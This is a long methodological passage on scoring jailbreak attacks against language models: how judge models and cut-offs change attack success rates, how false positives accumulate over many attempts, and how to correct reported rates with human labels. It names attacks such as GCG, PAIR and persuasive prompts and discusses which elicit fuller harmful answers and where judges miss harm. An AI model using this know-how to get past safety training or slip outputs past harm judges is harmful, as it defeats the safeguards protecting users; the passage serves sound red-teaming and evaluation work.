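Among older rating judges, the GPT-4 Judge receives OpenAI's usage policy and rates how harmful a response is, while PAIR's judge rates how far a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. Neither rates how helpful the response is, so a rude answer with no useful content can score high on both scales. Souly and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. By the same calculation as before, the GPT-4 Judge gave responses that people found useless an average of about 0.28 and PAIR's judge gave them about 0.20, compared with 0.04 from either StrongREJECT version.

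Both older judges had lower errors than the fine-tuned StrongREJECT version on the helpful responses. But a judge that gives nearly everything a high score will have low errors on responses that deserve high scores, and both older judges ranked the attacks poorly.

Evaluators often deal with this generosity by counting only the top rating as a success, as with PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack. That removes many false successes but makes the ASR depend on the difference between a 9 and a 10. Suppose a judge rates 100 responses:

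| Rating | Responses | After a change of judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 27 |
| ASR, top rating only | 15% | 27% |
| Mean, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The second judge rates slightly higher and turns half of the 9s into 10s, which nearly doubles the ASR but hardly moves the mean. Providers of closed models can update or retire a model at any time, so a change of judge is a practical risk for anyone who compares new results with old ones. The top-rating rule also counts a 9 as a complete failure, though such a response would probably satisfy an attacker.

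JailJudge, an open judge, also writes its reasons and then a rating from 1 (complete refusal) to 10 (full compliance). An evaluator can set a threshold at any rating from 2 to 10 without reading log-probabilities. However, JailJudge's ROC results on filtered attack responses were close to chance, so a fine scale does not guarantee a good ranking.

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" means that some applications would allow the content and others wouldn't, not that the response partly complies. A complete answer to a borderline question can be controversial, while half of a recipe for a nerve agent is still unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so evaluators should report which mode they used or give both rates. An evaluator who runs the model locally can also read the probabilities of all three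 labels. If "controversial" has a probability of 0.5 and "unsafe" has 0.2, the harm score is 0.7 in strict mode and 0.2 in loose mode, but neither score measures how fully the response complies.

### Grading a request in parts

*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades a response by how well it answers each part of the harmful request. A language model first splits the request into at most five sub-questions and assigns them weights that add up to 1. A second step removes sentences unrelated to the request, such as role-play, from the response. The judge then matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions and scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The grade is the weighted sum of these scores.

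In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a bomb and the target model replies with a list of baking ingredients. The sub-questions cover materials (weight 0.35), assembly (0.45) and detonation (0.20). Materials and detonation score 0 and the vague assembly steps score 0.25, so the weighted grade is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125. Grades up to 0.25 count as failures, grades of 0.75 or more as full successes and everything in between as partial successes.

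Three people labelled each of 400 responses with the same three categories. JADES matched the majority label on 98.5% of responses when partial and full successes counted as one category, but on only 86.3% when they counted separately.

| Label | People | JADES |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 145 | 147 |
| Partly successful | 138 | 183 |
| Fully successful | 117 | 70 |

The 0.25 cut-off works very well on this sample. The 0.75 cut-off is too high, since JADES scored 48 of the 117 full successes as partial. Chu and colleagues took both cut-offs from general conventions about rating scales, and they suggest looking for better ones. JADES returns a number even though its judge is a closed model that returns only text, so an evaluator with labelled responses could lower the upper cut-off without running the judge again.

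The excessive strictness affects the paper's main results. Chu and colleagues rescored five known attacks with JADES. LAA, an attack built around a fixed prompt template, had an ASR of 93% on GPT-3.5 Turbo according to JailbreakBench's judge and 69% according to JADES, made up of 14% full successes and 55% partial ones. They conclude that most jailbreak successes are partial.

That conclusion is probably too strong. If JADES misses full successes at the same rate here as in the labelled sample, LAA's true rate of full success would be about 0.14 / 0.59, or just under 24%, which is about a third of all successes rather than a fifth. In the labelled sample, which covers the same attacks and target models, people rated 117 of 255 successes (46%) as full. Partial answers are clearly common, but they don't dominate in the human labels.

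The three categories also change how the attacks compare. These are the JADES results for Vicuna, an older open model, on 100 requests:

| Attack | Partial successes | Full successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 56% | 15% | 71% |
| JailbreakChat | 58% | 5% | 63% |
| GCG | 44% | 15% | 59% |
| LAA | 49% | 8% | 57% |
| PAIR | 36% | 2% | 38% |

JailbreakChat has a higher ASR than GCG but only a third as many full successes. JailbreakChat's long role-play prompts tended to produce short, general answers. PAIR often rewrote the request so heavily that the target answered a different question. LAA's template forced every answer into numbered steps, so when the request was for a script, the target outlined the script instead of writing it.

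Chu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model on their 400 responses. It flagged all 255 partial and full successes, but also 52 of the 145 failures. A low cut-off would explain why it flagged so many, even though it had scored helpful responses too low in its developers' own test. A cut-off that catches every partial success can also count vague answers as successes. The paper doesn't report the cut-off it used.

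A partial answer can also be detailed, confident and wrong. To test this, Chu and colleagues wrote 50 harmful questions with known answers and had two people label 200 responses to them. JADES matched the labels on 85% of responses, and on 97% after they added a step that checks each factual claim with a web search. Changing how a judge's probabilities are read probably couldn't improve accuracy as much, because a judge can't detect a false answer without the correct facts.

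JADES needs a judge model that will process harmful text. GPT-4o mini agreed closely with GPT-4o, the paper's default judge, but GPT-4.1 often refused to do so, and its agreement with GPT-4o was low.

Splitting a request into parts also gives probabilities a useful role. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers general answers, not jailbreaks, and has a judge answer "Yes" or "No" to one criterion at a time. It computes a probability of "Yes" for each criterion in the same way as a harm score, and combines the results into one score. Applied to a jailbreak with four equally weighted criteria, this might give:

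| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Response B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Response A almost certainly gives half of what the attacker asked for, but the judge's four numbers don't show how much response B gives. An evaluator who saves those numbers can have a person check only B, but the mean alone doesn't show which response needs checking.

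### Mean, distribution or several cut-offs

Many studies turn grades back into a yes/no result by counting everything above 0.5. Consider three invented attacks with 100 responses each:

| Attack | Grades | Share above 0.5 | Mean | Share at 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.625 | 100% | 0.625 | 0% |
| B | 60 at 1.0, 40 at 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% |
| C | All 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |

Attack A has an ASR of 100% and attack C has an ASR of 0%, but their responses differ by only one point on one of the two StrongREJECT ratings (4 and 3 for A, 3 and 3 for C). The rubric's instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt could therefore change an attack's ASR from 0% to 100%. Attack B ranks second, although it is the only one that ever elicits a complete answer.

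The mean score avoids the jump at a 0.5 threshold and is a good default for comparing attacks with the same judge. The introductory example in the StrongREJECT documentation uses it, reporting a mean of 0.45 for a simple jailbreak on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.17 for the plain requests. Reporting the 0.45 as an ASR of 45% would be a mistake, because the same mean could come from either 45 complete answers or 90 half-answers out of 100.

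Estimating a mean score usually takes fewer responses than estimating a success rate to the same precision. Souly and colleagues calculate that with their 313 prompts, the mean is accurate to within 0.046 with 90% confidence in the worst case, when half the grades are 0 and half are 1. If all grades were between 0.25 and 0.75, the margin would be at most 0.023.

Averaging the scores counts two half-answers as equal to one complete answer. This is roughly right for fake restaurant reviews, where three are about a third as useful as nine, but not for working malware or a chemical synthesis, where an answer with one missing step may be useless or may be all an expert needs. For requests like these, the evaluator should choose a cut-off that matches the harm and explain the choice.

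The mean score per attack can also understate what a persistent attacker could get. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak Souly and colleagues tested had a mean score of 0.74. When they took each prompt's highest score across all the jailbreaks, the mean rose to 0.95. Some of that increase may come from the judge's errors, because taking the maximum of dozens of grades favours responses that the judge overrated. People should check a sample of the highest-scoring responses before anyone publishes such a figure.

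When there is room for only a few numbers, three percentages are more informative than one mean: the shares of responses that give any help, that give at least half and that are nearly complete. All three would be 60% for attack B, while attack A would have 100%, 100% and 0%. The evaluator should choose the cut-offs before looking at the results. If there is room for a chart, a histogram shows the full distribution of grades, including whether many are close to a cut-off.

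An evaluator with access to the rating probabilities can estimate these shares without assigning each response a single grade. In the previous section's example, the judge gave the restaurant reviews a 2 with probability 0.10, a 3 with 0.50, a 4 with 0.35 and a 5 with 0.05. The probability of a rating of at least 3 is therefore 0.90, and the probability of at least 4 is 0.40. Averaging these probabilities over all responses estimates the share at or above each cut-off, provided that the judge's rating probabilities are calibrated against human grades. The calibration studies covered earlier tested harmful-or-harmless labels, so an evaluator would first have to check the calibration of the ratings on their own human-graded sample.

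## Attack results scored again with another judge or cut-off

Rescoring an experiment can change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. The first was a keyword search for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, that gave each response a risk score. Any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. The third was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric and the same cut-off.

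The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over 150 cases, 50 requests on each of three models.

| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
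| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Neither the classifier nor the Qwen3 judge is stricter on every attack. Low-resource languages have the highest attack success rate under the keyword search and the classifier, but the lowest under the Qwen3 judge. Persuasive prompts have a success rate of 6.7% under the classifier and 52.7% under the Qwen3 judge, where they rank first.

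Some of this is judge error. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses chosen for the classifier in the low-resource test and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, which must include at least 21 of the translations.

The design generally can't separate four possible causes of the judges' disagreement. The judges define success differently, the classifier and the Qwen3 judge apply the 0.5 cut-off to different scales, all three make mistakes, and they didn't always score the same response. When an attack produced several responses to a request, the keyword search needed only one of them to pass, a separate model picked one for the classifier, and the Qwen3 judge used the highest grade it gave. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary either 0.5 cut-off, and they had no independent human labels for individual responses.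 Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, so it wasn't a neutral judge of them.

DeepInception produced only one response per request, so the choice of response can't explain why the classifier counted no successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 56.

The Qwen3 judge's cut-off can't explain the low-resource result either. The rubric's grades come in steps of 0.125, and the grades for all 150 cases add up to only 2.75. The four successes account for at least 2 of that. That leaves at most 0.75, enough for six other responses to score 0.125 each. Even with a cut-off just above 0, at most 10 of the 150 cases (6.7%) would count as successes.

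Ranking the attacks by mean grade, which needs no cut-off, gives the same order as the Qwen3 column except that DeepInception and AutoDAN swap places. Moving the Qwen3 judge's cut-off would therefore probably have changed little. The classifier could be different. With a lower cut-off, some DeepInception responses might have counted as successes, but the classifier's scores aren't published.

### When two rates can be compared

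Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Unequal numbers of attempts break the first condition. Yangsibo Huang and co-authors reported in 2023 that their attack had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%. Their attack succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses did, while GCG had only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 160 requests on Llama 2 7B without any attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, but a five-point gap is weak evidence that the jailbreak adds much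 beyond repeated sampling.

The second condition can fail even with one judge and equal attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. The formula from the threshold section shows how this happens:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Measured ASR |
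|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Equal accuracy hides the fact that the judge mostly misses harmful responses from model A and mostly raises false alarms on model B.

They also cite a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher ASR. A rule-based judge gave the paper's attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

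If a judge has the same error rates on two models and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, it ranks the models in their true order, apart from sampling noise. So if two judges rank the models differently, and not by chance, either they define success differently or at least one has different error rates on the two models. We can't determine from the attack success rates alone which explanation is right, or which model was safer. Changing a single judge's threshold can also reverse the order, because its error rates on each model change with the threshold.

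### Other judges on the same responses

Scoring saved responses again keeps the attempts and candidate selection the same. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used four judges to rescore responses from 40 comparisons between two versions of a prompt. The difference between the versions had the same direction and was statistically significant under all four judges. The attack success rates varied by judge because the judges scored responses differently when they contained the working structure of an attack without its harmful content.

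Using the wrong type of judge can distort attack success rates more. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared a guard classifier, which checks whether content is unsafe, with a judge that checks whether the response completes the request. The guard inflated success rates on encoding and code attacks by 41% to 68%, so the study rescored everything with the completion judge.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) examined multi-turn attacks and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Compared with the rates from each attack's own judge, success rates fell most for two attacks with permissive yes/no judges. Some drop is inevitable, since requiring unanimity can only remove successes, but the unequal drops mean that part of the original gap between attacks came from the judges.

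Changing the judge seems least likely to reverse the direction of an effect when the two conditions produce similar responses, as two versions of one prompt often do. The eight attacks in the first table produced stories, translations and step-by-step answers, so the judges could disagree much more.

### ASR plotted against the threshold

Published cut-offs vary even for the same kind of score. *ICON* (2026) counts a StrongREJECT grade of 0.25 or more as a success, a cut-off chosen in an earlier paper because it agreed best with human experts. A response rated 2 out of 5 on both rubric scales gets exactly 0.25, so it is a success in *ICON* but a failure under Nguyen and colleagues' cut-off. *InfoFlood* (2025) uses a different judge, which scores from 1 to 10, and counts only a 10 as a success.

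A better experiment would save every response, have several judges score all of them, and calculate the ASR at every threshold. The formula appears in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on image models:

ASR(t) = 100/N × (number of scores above t)

Plotting attack success rate against the judge's threshold gives each attack a falling curve, and the ranking of two attacks reverses wherever their curves cross. If one curve is above another throughout, no threshold can reverse their order under that judge. Human labels for a sample of responses would show which thresholds give the most accurate success rates. Anyone with the saved scores could draw the plot in minutes, without new responses or judge calls.

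*One Attack to Fool Them All* plots attack success rate against thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for two attacks on 19 models. But its score measures how closely the model's description of an altered image matches the attacker's intended image, so the results don't apply to harmful text.

The closest study of text jailbreaks is *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), which used the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge to compare six attacks on six open models. At a threshold of 0.5, the paper's attack and Best-of-N both had a 100% attack success rate on three of the models. When attack success rate was plotted against threshold, the paper's attack had the largest area under the curve on all six models.

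The area under the curve of attack success rate against threshold equals the mean score. For example, a response with a score of 0.7 counts as a success at every threshold below 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the average. When an attack makes many attempts at each request, the area is the mean of the highest score for each request. The area separates attacks that tie at a 100% success rate, but it can hide where their curves cross, because the attack with the larger area can still have a lower success rate at a strict threshold.

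*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applied cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to StrongREJECT grades for five models that read images, with 313 requests per condition. In an experiment with four versions of an attack, the versions' ranking by ASR changed with the cut-off on three models and stayed the same on one, while the fifth model's ASR was 0% at every cut-off. All the swaps were between neighbouring versions whose rates were statistically indistinguishable. In a second experiment with three versions, the ranking stayed the same on four models, and two versions swapped places at 0.7 on the other model.

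Changing the judge affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than changing the cut-off. Replacing the rubric with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model moved one condition's ASR by 18 percentage points, more than most of the effects under study. A person labelled 250 responses, with extra sampling of scores just above and below 0.5, and agreed with the judge on 80%.

The study also compared the grades without a cut-off, using a paired test on the same requests. This confirmed two of its main effects, and a difference that had been near zero at a cut-off of 0.5 stayed insignificant. An evaluator who has grades and only wants to compare two conditions can use this kind of test instead of choosing a cut-off.

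In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the threshold lowered the number of successes, but the gap between complete and incomplete prompts stayed at about 10%. The paper argues that any bias in the judge would affect both conditions equally, but a judge's error rates can differ between two kinds of response. A gap caused by judge errors could also persist when the threshold changes.

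These checks suggest that large differences between similar conditions usually remain after a moderate change of cut-off. No published study seems to plot how the full ranking of text attacks changes with the cut-off for several judges, using responses that people have also labelled.

### False positives over many attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three scoring methods. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the keyword search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge.

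A judge's false positives add up over attempts just as real successes do. If it wrongly flags each harmless response with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false positive in N responses is 1 − (1 − a)^N, which is 63% for a = 1% and N = 100. A false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce the Qwen3 judge's 50% ASR even if Llama 2 had never complied. An informal manual review found a real success for about 42% of the requests, so most of the 50% probably reflects real successes, but the ASR alone couldn't have shown this.

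A strict threshold helps most when each request is attempted many times. Suppose a judge with a threshold of 0.5 flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, and that raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers these rates to 60% and 0.05%. The table shows how often the judge would count a request as broken after 100 attempts.

| Harmful responses per attempt | Truly broken | Counted at 0.5 | Counted at 0.95 |
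|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63% | 5% |
| 1% | 63% | 85% | 48% |
| 5% | 99% | 100% | 95% |

The stricter threshold misses 40% of the harmful responses, but this matters little when an attack succeeds often, because the judge only has to flag one of several successes. It undercounts attacks that rarely succeed, however. Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to verify. An evaluator would need about 6,000 harmless responses without a false positive to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

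*Escaping Alignment* (2026) has the most detailed data on how attack results change with the judge. It scored the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B with two open judges. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In another run, with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, Granite Guardian counted all 400 requests as broken and the HarmBench classifier counted 395. When both judges had to flag the same response, 361 requests counted as broken.

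The researchers then labelled 500 responses from this run by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. They counted even partial or degraded help as harmful and left out 37 unclear cases.

| Verdict | Responses | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 88% |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged it | 169,052 | 12% |
| Only the HarmBench classifier flagged it | 6,118 | 73% |
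| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3% |

Only 14% of the responses that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. But 3 of a sample of 96 responses that neither judge flagged were also harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged responses include about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the two judges found between them. Including these raises the estimated true rate to about 3.7% of responses, which is close to Granite Guardian's figure because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

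Errors can't cancel in this way when one flagged response is enough to count a request as broken, so a judge can give a reasonable ASR per response but a meaningless one per request. On the 20 requests hardest to break, people found only 2 harmful responses among 97 that Granite Guardian alone had flagged. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests, or roughly 140 in 10,000 attempts.

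### Options without a threshold

An evaluator whose judge returns only text can require several positive verdicts per request. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts per request, requiring three positives instead of one lowers the chance of recording a successful attack on a model that gave no harmful responses from 63% to 8%. If 5% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 90% of those, the evaluator still records a successful attack for 91% of requests. The published rate needs a label such as "at least three flagged responses in 100", because it no longer measures whether the attack worked at least once.

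The required number of positives has to grow with the number of attempts. Requiring three would be useless in *Escaping Alignment*, where there are 140 false alarms per request. The number also has to be high enough for requests that produce more false alarms than average, as those 20 may have done.

An attack's success is more credible when the judge flags several responses to the same request. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its results for false positives by estimating the chance that at least one flagged response per request was a true positive. The correction lowered the ASR sharply in some settings, but it often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most runs had several flagged responses.

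Another option is to have a second judge check only the flagged responses. If it wrongly confirms 5% of the first judge's false positives, the combined false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, as low as with the strict threshold above. The second judge has to make different mistakes from the first, however, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear link between how much judges agreed on a request and how accurate they were. Requiring agreement also discards real successes. In *Escaping Alignment*, both judges flagged only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one had found.

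Calling the same judge ten times, as *The Great Pretender* does, is a weaker check because it removes only the false positives caused by random sampling. A judge that consistently scores a translation of the request as an answer will do so every time. For the requests that decide a result, a person can read the flagged responses one at a time and stop at the first real success.

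## Correcting and reporting attack success rates

Evaluators can use a judge's measured error rates to estimate the true attack success rate (ASR) from the reported one. Most tests of these correction methods used simulated data, chat preferences or exam questions, not jailbreaks, so evaluators should check the methods' assumptions before trusting the result.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In terms of sensitivity and specificity, the earlier formula for the measured ASR is

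reported ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

Collecting the terms that contain the true ASR gives

reported ASR = (1 − specificity) + J × true ASR

where J is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Solving for the true ASR gives

true ASR = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges and provides the code.

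In Gao's comparison with human labels, the HarmBench classifier flagged 263 of 270 harmful responses (a sensitivity of 0.974) and passed 274 of 326 harmless ones (a specificity of 0.8405). Suppose it now flags 40 of 200 responses to a new attack, a reported ASR of 20%. The correction gives

(0.200 + 0.8405 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.8405 − 1) = 0.0405 / 0.8145 ≈ 0.05

So if the classifier's error rates are the same on the new attack, only about 10 of the 40 flagged responses are harmful.

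The formula can give a negative number. For example, it would correct a reported ASR of 12% to −5%, which the code from Lee and colleagues sets to 0. Chance can easily produce a result slightly below zero. But a reported ASR of 5% would be corrected to −13%, which is too low to be explained by chance. The classifier's false-positive rate would almost certainly be lower on the new responses than on the labelled ones, so the evaluator shouldn't use the correction.

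### The margin of error

The usual 95% margin for 20% of 200 responses is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 5.5 percentage points. The corrected figure is less certain, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates and dividing by J magnifies every error. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty:

standard error = √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J

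Here r is the reported ASR on n responses, θ is the corrected ASR, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless responses, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.00080, 0.00037 and almost zero. The standard error is 0.042, which gives a margin of 8.2 points.

Their full interval makes some adjustments for small samples:

1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind the sensitivity, and do the same for the specificity.
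2. Add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged responses to the test results (for a 95% interval).
3. Recalculate θ and the standard error from the adjusted figures.
4. Shift the centre of the interval by 7.68 × [θ · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ − (1 − θ) · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀].
5. Cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

In the example, step 4 moves the centre down by only 0.3 points.

| Method | Estimated ASR | 95% interval |
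|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | 14% to 26% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% | 0% to 13% |

The two intervals don't overlap. The uncorrected interval accounts only for sampling error in the 200 responses, so judging more responses would narrow it around the wrong value. Even with unlimited responses, the corrected margin would still be 4.6 points, because it would then depend entirely on the 596 labelled responses.

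Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate in about 95% of simulations at every rate. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

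The correction adds noise, which can matter more than the bias it removes. In a test on human preferences between chatbots, Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate, with 10% of the data labelled. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected rates never gave the right ranking, and the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, a better judge for this task, correction lowered the share of trials with the right ranking from 86% to 46%. With 40% of the data labelled, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

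### Where to spend the human labels

For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues derive the split between harmless and harmful responses that makes the interval shortest:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

They suggest first labelling about ten harmless and ten harmful responses to get rough error rates. For the HarmBench classifier and a reported ASR of 20%, 200 labels should cover about 182 harmless and 18 harmful responses, a ratio of about 10 to 1. At a low ASR, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which can be measured only on harmless responses.

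An evaluator can't know whether a response is harmful before someone labels it. But a random sample of responses from a well-defended model will be mostly harmless, which is close to the best split between harmful and harmless responses. Choosing responses by the judge's verdict would distort the estimates of both error rates unless the evaluator reweights the results.

People can also measure the ASR directly by labelling every response. If they labelled all 200 responses in the example and found 5% harmful, the margin would be 3.0 points, compared with 8.2 for the corrected judge. This would cost less than $400 at the price Souly and colleagues paid. Labelling every response is probably the best option for a test of this size.

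Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise ASR estimate than using the same number of labels directly, assuming that the judge can score unlimited responses. By their formula, the corrected HarmBench classifier is more precise only if the true ASR is between about 21% and 95%. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 0.854 to be more precise at even one ASR. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences met the condition for that task, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier one. For a well-defended model, which has a low ASR, the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore mainly useful when the evaluator can reuse existing labels.

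### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction: multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. With the classifier's published precision of 0.835, the 20% ASR in the example becomes 16.7%. That is more than three times the Rogan–Gladen estimate and outside its interval.

The shortcut fails because precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful, which was 45% in Gao's sample. In the next table, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the true ASR changes.

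| True ASR | Reported ASR | Actual precision | Reported ASR × 0.835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| 20% | 32% | 60% | 27% |
| 45% | 53% | 83% | 44% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% | 68% |

The shortcut's result is about right only when the new responses and the labelled sample contain roughly the same share of harmful responses. For a model that never complies, the shortcut still gives an ASR of 13%.

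Even with the right precision, the shortcut doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision times reported ASR is the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful, which equals sensitivity times true ASR. The resulting error is small for the HarmBench classifier, which misses 2.6% of harmful responses, but Qwen2.5-7B missed 83% in Gao's test. If 10% of responses were harmful, Qwen2.5-7B's reported ASR would be 2.6%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.94 would lower that to 2.4%. Gao acknowledges that the shortcut doesn't correct for low recall.

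*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the precision on each attack's own flagged responses, which avoids the problem of a changing share of harm. But its corrected rates still leave out any harm the filter missed.

A complete correction also needs labels for a random sample of unflagged responses:

true ASR = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

The hand-labelled sample in *Escaping Alignment*, which included unflagged responses, allowed this calculation.

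### Borrowed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones, but the share of harmful responses may differ between the two sets. Lee and colleagues tested this by fixing the true rate at 50% and varying the harmful share of the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed accurate, while other methods' estimates drifted.

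When the ASR is low, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the corrected ASR. In the worked example, a specificity of 0.80 on the new attack would make the corrected ASR 0%, and one of 0.90 would make it 11%. The interval of 0% to 13% allows only for chance in the labelled sample, not for a different specificity on the new attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues give several reasons why judges' error rates change across target models and attacks. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's styles of safe response for compliance, an error they rarely made on other models. Attacks that add nonsense strings can make a target hallucinate answers, which common judges tend to flag. One judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker.

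Error rates can also vary by subject. The judge in the *AI Security Leaderboard* misses 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true ASR were 30% in both subjects and the false-positive rate were the same, correcting with the judge's overall error rates would give about 26% for biology and 35% for cybersecurity.

Borrowed error rates are most dangerous in comparisons. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, but the judge reports 46% for model A and 60% for model B. If an evaluator measured the judge's errors only on model A and used them to correct both rates, A's would become 50%, which is right, and B's would become 73%. The false gap grows from 14 to 23 points because the correction divides it by J.

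Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased that apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). With separate error rates for each model, the interval contained the true difference but ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

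Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Mistral Large's J on biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning. But the check can miss a problem. On maths questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a significant deficit of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

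An evaluator comparing two attacks or targets therefore needs some labels from each. If that is too expensive, reporting the raw rates with a clear warning is probably better than applying a shared correction.

### What a harm score adds

The same correction applies to a text-only judge. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compares a GPT-4 judge with human labels on 100 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a false-negative rate of 13.2%. These rates imply that 62 of the responses were harmless and 38 were harmful. If this judge gave an ASR of 20% on 200 responses, the corrected ASR would be about 18%, with an interval from 8% to 28%. For the HarmBench classifier, the corrected ASR was 5% for the same reported ASR of 20%.

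But the evaluator can correct a plain verdict only at its one operating point. If the true ASR were 1%, the GPT-4 judge would give an ASR of about 5.7%, nearly all of it from false positives. With a harm score, the evaluator could raise the threshold and correct the ASR at the new threshold.

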